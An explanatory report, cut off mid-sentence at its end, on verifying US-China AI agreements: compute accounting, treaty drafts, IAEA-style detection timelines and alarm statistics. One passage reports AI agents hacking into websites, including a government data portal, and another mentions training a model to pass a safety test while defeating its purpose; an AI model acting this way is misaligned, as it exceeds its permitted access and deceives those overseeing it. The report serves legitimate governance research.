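# Designing verification for international AI agreements, and deciding when coordination should begin

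## What verifying an AI agreement means and where diplomacy stands

Verification is any process by which the parties to an international agreement judge whether the others are complying. In an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), the parties might promise to limit the size of new AI systems, ban some military use, or test a system before releasing it. People who design such checks borrow from arms control, especially nuclear inspections, but AI is harder to observe because the data centers where it runs look much the same from outside whatever their computers are doing. As of December 2026, the United States and China have begun talking about AI risks and have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not accepted any limit on AI development that either could check.

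### Two rivals and a limit

Suppose two states are building ever more capable AI, and each would accept a limit if it could see the other keep it. If both keep the limit, each gets 3 points. If both race ahead, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from a group centred on Oxford University, uses to explain why states without verification can be unable to reach a deal they both want.

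Suppose a check catches cheating with probability *p*, early enough for the other state to drop the limit as well. Against a rival that keeps its word, a state that cheats gets 4 if it escapes notice and 1 if it is caught, an average of 4 − 3*p*. An honest state gets 3, so cheating yields less than honesty once *p* exceeds one third.

The scores are invented, but they show how likely detection has to be to deter cheating. A modest chance is enough when secret cheating gains little. If the score for a successful secret race rises from 4 to 10, as might be right if the winner gained a lasting military advantage, *p* has to exceed seven ninths, or nearly 80%. The example also assumes that both states prefer shared restraint to an open race. A state that expects to win an open race, and prefers that outcome to shared restraint, has no reason to sign, however good the inspections are.

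The party showing that it complies is the prover, and the party checking is the verifier. In a mutual agreement each state is both, and each has secrets in both roles. The prover wants to hide its military work and its companies' methods. The verifier may also need to keep its tests secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for whether a model knows how to make biological weapons, which may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A prover that has seen the test in advance can also train its model to pass while defeating the purpose of the rule.

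Unilateral verification, which includes satellite photographs and spying, needs no help from the other side. It can reveal a new data center and the power lines feeding it, but it reveals little about what the machines inside are doing. Harack and his co-authors therefore focus mostly on cooperative verification, in which the prover takes part, for example by admitting inspectors or installing monitoring equipment. They cite the late Cold War as evidence that better tools widen the choice of agreements. New ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

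Parties can cooperate without handing over secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has run a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them, without any party revealing its data to the others. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models. He does not think it would be safe for state secrets, because industry built the underlying hardware protections for commercial customers, not to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

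### Why the checks centre on chips

Training creates or changes an AI model. Inference runs a finished one, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consume compute, meaning AI chips and their processing capacity. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total follows from a simple product:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per chip per second × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

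A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, performs about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP if it runs at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A verifier that knows how many chips a state owns and how fast they are can use the same arithmetic to put an upper bound on the training that state could have done in a given period, without inspecting any code.

The other two main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, can't be counted the way chips can because they are information. An engineer can copy them onto a drive, or carry the important idea out of the building in her head, without removing the original. A chip is a physical object that has to be manufactured, shipped, housed, powered and cooled. Only a handful of companies design the most advanced chips, and fewer still can manufacture them, so a verifier has few places to start from. Harack and colleagues also argue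 that checks built around hardware should outlast changes in technique, because AI-specialized chips far outperform other hardware at AI work and any future method will still have to run on some kind of hardware.

A verifier who knows that a state has 10,000 chips still cannot tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a rule that treats the two differently requires some view of the computing itself. Harack and his co-authors deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many separate data centers with little loss of efficiency, so checks would have to cover small facilities as well as large ones. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty may have to cover that work too.

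A chip count also cannot rest on American sales records. "China makes chips too," President Trump told reporters in November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese producers are "probably many years behind" but also notes that Chinese buyers are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they build their own supply. The more of its chips China makes at home, the more a verifier needs access to Chinese factories.

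### Changing capabilities and slow preparation

Two problems affect every part of this subject. One is that AI capabilities change while an agreement is in force. Suppose two states agree never to train a model with more than a fixed number of FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability achieved with a given amount of computation, keeps rising as researchers find better methods. After a few years, a model well under the limit may do things that only a forbidden model could have done when the agreement was signed. The danger the states meant to prevent could then arrive even though both were complying and every check confirmed it. More capable AI also increases the gain from cheating, which in the example of the two rivals raised the required chance of detection from one third to nearly four fifths.

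The other problem is lead time, the interval between deciding to build a verification measure and having it tested and installed. Harack and colleagues rate whether states could verify possible agreements today and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a shared international project, or one to share knowledge of AI risks if the sender can tolerate the chance of misuse. The rating for rules on what data centers compute goes from "no" today to "yes" after five years, and the rating for joint detection of computational emergencies goes from "no" to "maybe". For AI-enabled weapons, it goes only from "very limited" to "limited", because the devices are mobile and no military wants them examined.

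These ratings are expert judgments. Nobody has built the full system for data centers, and the five-year estimate assumes a serious effort that governments have not started. The checks available when leaders want them will depend on work done years earlier, and the AI that leaders then have to govern may be quite different from the AI that engineers designed those checks for.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

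The main official forum is a dialogue on AI that Chinese and American officials first held in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks. This is according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which reports a briefing by China's commerce ministry. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. The leaders did endorse a continuing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described the outcome similarly but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

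The incident channel addresses the risk that one government will mistake an AI incident for a deliberate attack by the other. OpenAI, the American developer, has acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would persuade the other that it was not under deliberate attack. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the channel's purpose was prompt warning of serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government has publicly defined an "incident" or named the officials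 who would run the channel.

None of this limits AI development. It also doesn't let one state check another, since each will learn only what the other decides to report. In the Oxford report's terms, it would count as sharing knowledge about risks, which is among the easier things for rivals to do. The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and was meant to fill in the details of cooperation. As of early December, neither side appears to have published any results from it.

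On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and raises the question of whether human involvement would mean approving a whole operation or confirming every strike. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision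 to use nuclear weapons.

As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen understanding restricts one use of AI but not its development. Nobody has said how either side would check compliance, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice. The lack of published checks is unsurprising, because Harack and his co-authors expect verification in the area it covers to stay weak even after five years of work.

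Trump went further on 20 November and announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or how they would apply in the two countries, and he gave no date. They could become a real limit, though Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking before the Shenzhen meeting, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The US imposed that month's firmest constraint on compute without China's agreement. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers.

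Calls for restraint have also come from outside government. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, but a letter cannot bind a state or give one state a right to inspect another. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal, which the China technology analyst Poe Zhao discusses in an interview with The Indian Express. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to training, and checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. This could slow development if companies adopted it, but the evaluators would not work for a foreign government. Amodei also pairs the idea with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh those competitive effects along with the safety benefits. Asked about the calls to slow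 down, China's foreign ministry objected to "threat narratives" and took no position on any specific mechanism.

The White House accord, which six American companies signed in late September, has the most definite timetable. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (which some accounts list as SpaceX) voluntarily pledged to strengthen their internal oversight. Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, which CNA (2026) reports from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and the companies are to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways (quoted more fully in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls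 are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

These milestones don't limit how large or capable a model may become. They introduce outside auditors, but the companies hire the auditors themselves, and nothing in the published milestones gives a foreign government access to the findings. China's domestic rules don't give Washington such access either. Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, but these inspections involve only Beijing and its own companies. China's newest safety framework, which is guidance, calls for developers to validate safety during training.

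## Choosing a rule that can be checked

The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions is too vague for an inspector to test. A testable version might require that no drone of a certain model fire until an officer has entered a command, and that every drone log those commands. The inspector would then know which machines to examine and which records to request. But the narrower wording leaves out every other weapon, and an officer who approved each strike without looking at it would satisfy the rule.

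Any agreement on AI has to turn its aim into a rule, and that rule into a claim that evidence could contradict. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". The Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western researchers together, convened the group that wrote the paper and published it on 24 November.

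### Four aims and the claims behind them

The table takes four aims that governments might have and gives one possible rule for each.

| Aim | Rule | Claim to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of large training runs | Each state reports any run above a set number of FLOP before it starts | The register includes every run above that size | Chip counts, power use, records of what each data center computed |
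| Cap on training | No run may exceed a set number of FLOP | No run exceeded it | The same, plus checks on the true size of each large job |
| Safety tests before deployment | Developers may not release a model widely until it passes agreed tests | The model now in use is the one that passed | Results from a secure test, a digital fingerprint of the tested model, deployment records |
| Limits on AI R&D automation | AI systems may do no more than a set share of a developer's research | The share stayed below the limit | Logs of AI use inside the company, division of chips between research and customers, staff interviews |

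A state can comply with the warning rule by filling in a form, but it is hard to check that the state has declared every run. A register might describe twelve runs accurately and omit a thirteenth. The verifier therefore needs an independent estimate of how much computing the state could have done. Even a complete register only gives the other side time to react to a dangerous run, and doesn't stop it.

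A cap stops large training runs, but the size of a model's initial training is only sometimes a proxy for risk, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which uses a training limit as one of its test cases. Scher and Thiergart would ideally make approval depend on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to build and use, but they think AI safety is still too poorly understood for that. A cap on initial training also leaves developers free to improve a finished model with further training, called post-training, or to get better answers from it by using more computation for inference.

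Testing comes closer to measuring the danger itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much each new frontier model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and show by further tests that it had done so, before deploying the model on a large scale. Scher and Thiergart point to three difficulties in checking such a result: the verifier has to know it tested the right model, both sides have to keep their secrets during the test, and the test has to measure what it is meant to measure. Better security can help with the first two, but the third depends on the science of testing AI models, which is still at an early stage.

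The timing of a test also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an American framework built around a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. A foreign verifier could confirm that every step of such a procedure had taken place without learning whether anyone had judged the model safe.

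A test before release also misses whatever a company does with the model before releasing it. China's binding rules, which Zhao describes in The Indian Express, apply to public services, for example, so a model that stays inside the laboratory need not trigger them. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole organization, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

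Internal use also includes AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this automation through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms, but *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes how they would do it if it became necessary. They would first specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed one would then get incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

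A limit on AI's share of research needs a unit of measurement, and the obvious units work badly. Suppose AI systems may do no more than half of a developer's research. If an AI system designs, writes and runs an experiment and a human approves it, the developer can record the experiment as human work. Counting the chips that AI systems use for research is also unreliable, because the same model on the same chips can answer a customer one minute and design a training method the next. The verifier ends up relying on internal logs and employees' statements, both of which the developer can influence. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Agreeing on a unit would be a useful early step in that work, because inspectors can't measure AI's share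 of research if the two governments define it differently.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Different rules need much of the same checking. Baker and colleagues argue that to check most rules on AI models, data and code, a verifier must first identify which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever tests the agreement requires. They divide the work into four subgoals. The first two concern computing that a state has declared under the agreement, and the other two concern computing it has not declared.

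- 1A: Declared models and their outputs came from the process that the state described. Without this check, a developer could submit a tame model for testing and deploy another one.
- 1B: The declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a test score below a limit. A property can also concern design. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes, among rules that states might adopt, a requirement that AI systems reason in a form that people can monitor.
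- 2A: The declared work accounts for the use of all known data centers. Otherwise a site could report its customer service honestly and train a forbidden model at night.
- 2B: No one has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could carry out a violation.

Subgoal 2A is essentially a bookkeeping task, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few to have allowed a violation.

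A low cap on training runs is much harder to check than a high one, even before anyone looks for hidden chips. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example has 24 million chip-hours available over its 100 days, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 694,000 of them, or 2.9%. If the agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, verified work has to account for more than 97% of the cluster's time. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, the unexplained share can reach almost 29%. The allowance is smaller if developers can spread one run over many sites, as Harack and his co-authors assume. With ten such clusters working together, a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows only about 0.3% of each cluster's time to go unexplained.

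Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could cover all four subgoals if fully built. Three are technical (features inside chips, devices on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review, and it covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

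Success on all four subgoals would still not settle which limits an agreement should set. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier can establish that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations, or that it scores below Y on a risk test, without establishing that X and Y address the danger. Suppose the agreed test covers biological weapons, but the model is very good at breaking into power grids. The agreement would fail even if every declaration were true and the inspectors did their jobs. Choosing X and Y takes separate research into what AI systems can do, and the agreement needs a procedure for changing them.

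### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues present oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary ways of checking claims. They say that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside AI companies is an example of oversight. According to Zhao, the evaluators would have the same access as employees, so they could deal with loosely defined claims. An evaluator who spends months in a laboratory may notice that humans are approving AI-designed experiments without reading them, which a chip count would not reveal. But a rival government may refuse evaluators the access they need, and they also need enough time and staff. The United Nations' *Verification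 of Frontier AI* (2025) observes that the EU, the US and China already have initiatives in which official bodies audit AI developers and developers report on their own systems, but adds that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University recommends records that reveal any tampering and show which model a developer ran, which tools it used and what actions it took. Cryptography can add proof that a computation took place. The data stay private, as in the OpenMined demonstration, and the other party can still confirm that the right program ran on the right data, according to Lawfare. This works for a claim such as "this model scored below Y", but not for a claim that something doesn't exist. A state could prove a hundred statements about its declared models and still have an undeclared data center, so proof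 alone can't complete subgoal 2B.

The third approach, infrastructure, brings to mind equipment in or around the data center, such as chips that log their own activity or devices that record traffic between machines. This equipment can monitor everything that happens at a known site, so it is the natural fit for subgoal 2A. But someone has to find the site first, and someone both sides trust has to build the equipment.

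The warning rule could begin with human oversight and some satellite photographs. Safety tests rely on cryptographic proof and a way to confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested. A cap on training requires equipment in data centers and people to look for hidden data centers.

### A complete draft with a cap

The most detailed public design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, is likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence,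 possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft has the parties presume that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorization is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors then have to measure the computation but don't have to prove what the developer intended. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they say that no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

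The main limits fall into bands. The last column shows how long a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

| Training computation | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
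| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban | More than ten weeks |

The last row is meant for models that existed before the agreement. Developers have already published many of these, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could stop large modifications.

The size of cluster that a state must register is based on the time column. Any group of linked chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility. A hobbyist could own a few powerful chips, but anyone trying to reach the banned level on an unregistered cluster would need about two years. States would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate their clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

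The effect of the limits depends on how the draft counts operations and runs. Chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so a developer could make a run look smaller by choosing a convenient way of counting. To prevent this, the draft counts either the raw operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Read literally, however, the limits apply to each run separately, so a developer could put an old model through several rounds of post-training, each just under 10^23 FLOP. The approval requirement closes much of that gap, because inspectors would see every round above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse the next one.

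For a run in the middle band, the state must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. A new Coalition Technical Body coordinates the monitoring, can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities, and passes everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. Each government also runs its own verification effort, so neither has to depend on the new body's judgment. An Executive Council sits above the technical body and initially has two members, the United States and China. Its decisions require consensus, although the head of the technical body can change a threshold for 30 days in an emergency.

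The Council must unanimously approve each "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, so either power could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would still have consequences, because, as Baker and colleagues note, parties can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation itself, or presume that the refusing state has something to hide, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But under the MIRI draft, the same Council also decides whether a violation occurred. In a serious dispute between the two leading members, the formal process could stall, and each would rely on its own intelligence and decide its own response.

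The draft would still let companies run existing models for customers, under monitoring that checks the chips are not training new ones. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors track them. Developers could build specialized systems for medicine or self-driving cars, and the technical body could authorize some of these even above 10^24 FLOP. The draft does restrict research into more efficient training and better chips, because progress there would let developers do more within the same limit.

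The largest weakness in the permitted part is the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an old one isn't doing dangerous work. They accepted this weakness because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much on their own. A year later, Fist and Khan found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI R&D, though they were less sure how much this would speed up AI capabilities. If existing models can already do a large share of the research, a ban on new training would still permit the most important activity, and the agreement would also need rules on inference.

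The draft also restricts much smaller amounts of computing than Baker and colleagues considered. At the speed assumed earlier, 2,000 chips working for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the banned level. Baker and colleagues' cautious optimism about large-scale computing therefore doesn't extend to clusters of 17 chips, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find. The limit would also constrain developers immediately, since they had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Arms control has set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the great naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise, and acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist.

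### Declaring without a cap

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above 10^24 FLOP before it began and to let each other monitor it, but set no upper limit. Searching for hidden chips would be about as hard as under a cap at the same level, because in both cases the verifier has to rule out large unreported runs. Inside known data centers, the cap might even be easier to verify. If all large training is illegal, inspectors can restrict the connections between chips so that a site can answer users but can't train efficiently, and any sign of a large run is evidence of a violation. If large training is legal, inspectors have to distinguish the declared run from an undeclared one beside it, which brings them closer to the code and data that companies most want to protect.

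The declaration rule is still easier to verify to a useful standard, because states have less reason to cheat and mistakes do less harm. A state that hides a run gains only secrecy, because it could have trained the same model openly. In the example of the two rivals, a smaller chance of detection was enough to deter cheating when the gain from it was smaller. If a register misses one run in ten, the parties still have warning of the other nine, whereas a cap that misses one in ten may fail completely if that run produces the system they feared.

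The cap does more when it works, because a declaration leaves both states free to race, and news that a rival has begun an enormous run could push the other to start its own. Disclosure provides information for later decisions. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has this purpose within one jurisdiction. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. California can enforce its law on companies that do business there, but two rival states have no common authority above them, so each would need its own way to check the other's declarations.

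Governments could use the declaration rule as a step towards the cap. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of their agreement that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures. The register, the inspectors and the habit of answering questions would all be useful later, but how much of that experience carried over would depend on the threshold. If the register covered only the largest training runs, inspectors would learn to watch a limited number of very large sites, while MIRI's cap would require them to account for every cluster worth more than about half a million dollars.

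## Setting how certain, how fast and how intrusive checks must be

A register of training runs gives warning only if a hidden run is discovered while the other side can still respond. Before choosing equipment, negotiators have to decide how quickly a check must detect cheating, how reliable it must be, and how much of the inspected state's other business it may expose. These choices affect one another because more frequent checks produce more false alarms, and the evidence needed to tell them from real ones is often in places that states want to keep closed.

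### Detection before completion

Time to violation is how long a cheating state needs to complete the forbidden act once it starts. Nuclear inspectors have used a version of this idea for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, starts from a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The table lists conversion times from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary alongside detection goals from the 2001 edition.

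| Starting material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that a cheating state has already built every facility, practised with dummy materials and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Under the agency rule quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time. The goals in the table are looser. For plutonium metal, the one-month goal is three or four times the conversion time, so inspectors could meet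 it and still arrive after the state had finished the bomb's nuclear parts.

In an AI agreement, the compute threshold takes the place of the significant quantity, and the time to violation is a division:

time to violation = threshold in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per chip per second × share of that peak achieved)

The earlier cluster of 10,000 chips, each about as fast as an Nvidia H100, performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% of its peak, so it completes a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If inspectors visit every quarter, a state can start the run the day after they leave and finish it two months before they return.

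Surprise visits help little unless they are frequent. If inspectors arrive at random, four times a year on average, the chance that at least one visit falls within those 29 days is 27%. A 90% chance of detection requires a visit every 12 or 13 days on average, even if inspectors always recognize the run when they see it. That calculation counts a visit on the 28th day as a success, though it would leave too little time to act. If analysts need a week to interpret the evidence and governments need two weeks to respond, the gap between checks can't exceed about eight days.

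The time varies enormously with the threshold and the number of chips:

| Chips used for the hidden run | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A state with ten times as many chips can finish a training run in about a tenth of the time, whereas ten times as much plutonium doesn't let a state make its first bomb ten times faster. The inspection schedule therefore has to be based on the largest group of chips a state could use for one run. If that group could finish the run in hours or a few days, inspectors could not visit often enough, and equipment at the site would have to record continuously.

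It would also be prudent to assume a capable cheat, as is usual in nuclear verification. Baker and colleagues use a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100, which the chip can reach with less precise arithmetic. At that speed, the 29-day run takes 15 days. Better training methods will further shorten the time needed to reach any given level of capability.

Some cheating is slow. The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from a protracted one, in which small amounts add up over an accounting period. A data center's operator could also divert computing time gradually. If 5% of the 10,000-chip cluster's time secretly went to the forbidden run, the run would take about 19 months. A quarterly audit could catch that in time, provided its accounts were accurate enough to show the missing 5%. An agreement therefore needs a fast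 check for the sudden use of a whole cluster and a slower, more exact one for gradual diversion.

Late detection is also worse for AI than for plutonium, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can lock it up. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, points out that finding a prohibited run after a state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Interrupting a run may also be too late, since engineers save copies of the model during training. If inspectors stop the 29-day run on day 26, the state still has a model with about 90% of its training, which it could finish elsewhere in three days. The parties would need a rule for what happens to saved copies, and grounds to intervene well before a run ends.

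### What an alarm is worth

Imagine 1,000 inspections in a world where 5% of the inspected sites are cheating. The check catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. Of the 50 cheating sites, 45 set off the alarm. So do about 47 or 48 of the 950 honest ones. An alarm therefore means cheating only about 49% of the time, even though the check sounds accurate. In general:

chance of cheating after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

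The prior is the chance of cheating the verifier assumed before the check. The detection and false-alarm rates in this example match nuclear practice. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA used 90% as its "high" detection probability and 20% as its "low" one. It usually set the false-alarm probability at 5% or less to limit how many discrepancies inspectors must investigate.

| Prior chance of cheating | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of cheating after an alarm | Chance of cheating after no alarm |
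|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% | 9.5% |

A clean result from the weak check in the third row barely changes the verifier's estimate of the chance of cheating, which falls from 5% to 4.2%. The last row shows why two governments can disagree about the same inspection. After a clean result, a government that began with a 5% suspicion is nearly certain of compliance, while one that began at 50% still sees almost a one-in-ten chance of cheating. Baker and colleagues mention 90% credence as a level that a verifier might consider sufficient, but the first government was already 95% confident before the inspection. The parties would do better to write detection and false-alarm rates into the agreement, because engineers can measure those in trials.

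The stated detection rate should also be the rate for the weakest part of the system. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run in a known data center but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center, the overall chance of detection is close to 20%, below the one-third needed to deter cheating in the first example of the two rivals. This approximation fails if the weakly guarded route is much more expensive, or if a state combines small violations along several routes.

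More frequent checks produce more false alarms unless the false-alarm rate per check falls. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest site checked weekly can expect two or three a year, and has only a 7% chance of having none. A hundred such sites would produce about 260 a year. To average one false alarm per site every ten years, the weekly check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

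A second test helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose the verifier acts only when two tests with the same 90% and 5% rates both raise an alarm. A double alarm then means cheating about 94% of the time, but the two tests together catch only 81% of cheats. These figures don't hold if one cause can trigger false alarms in both tests. For example, a cooling failure might disturb the power readings and force the operator to move jobs between machines, making the network records look suspicious too.

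### Agreeing in advance what to do about doubtful findings

If an alarm is about as likely to be wrong as right, an agreement that collapses at the first alarm won't last long, but one that ignores alarms won't deter anyone. Nuclear inspectors handle this by grading what they find. In the 2001 glossary, a discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors see, and many have innocent explanations. Possible anomalies include discrepancies of one significant quantity or more, broken seals, unreported changes to a facility and refusals to admit inspectors. A 2017 book chapter from the American think tank FDD notes that failure to meet an inspection goal is not in itself evidence that a state has diverted material.

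Baker and colleagues list responses that become steadily more costly: asking for clarification, running a focused investigation, applying more intrusive checks to one narrow matter, demanding a temporary pause of a computing cluster, and imposing partial penalties. They don't attach deadlines, but the time to violation implies some. For the 10,000-chip cluster, a schedule could look like this:

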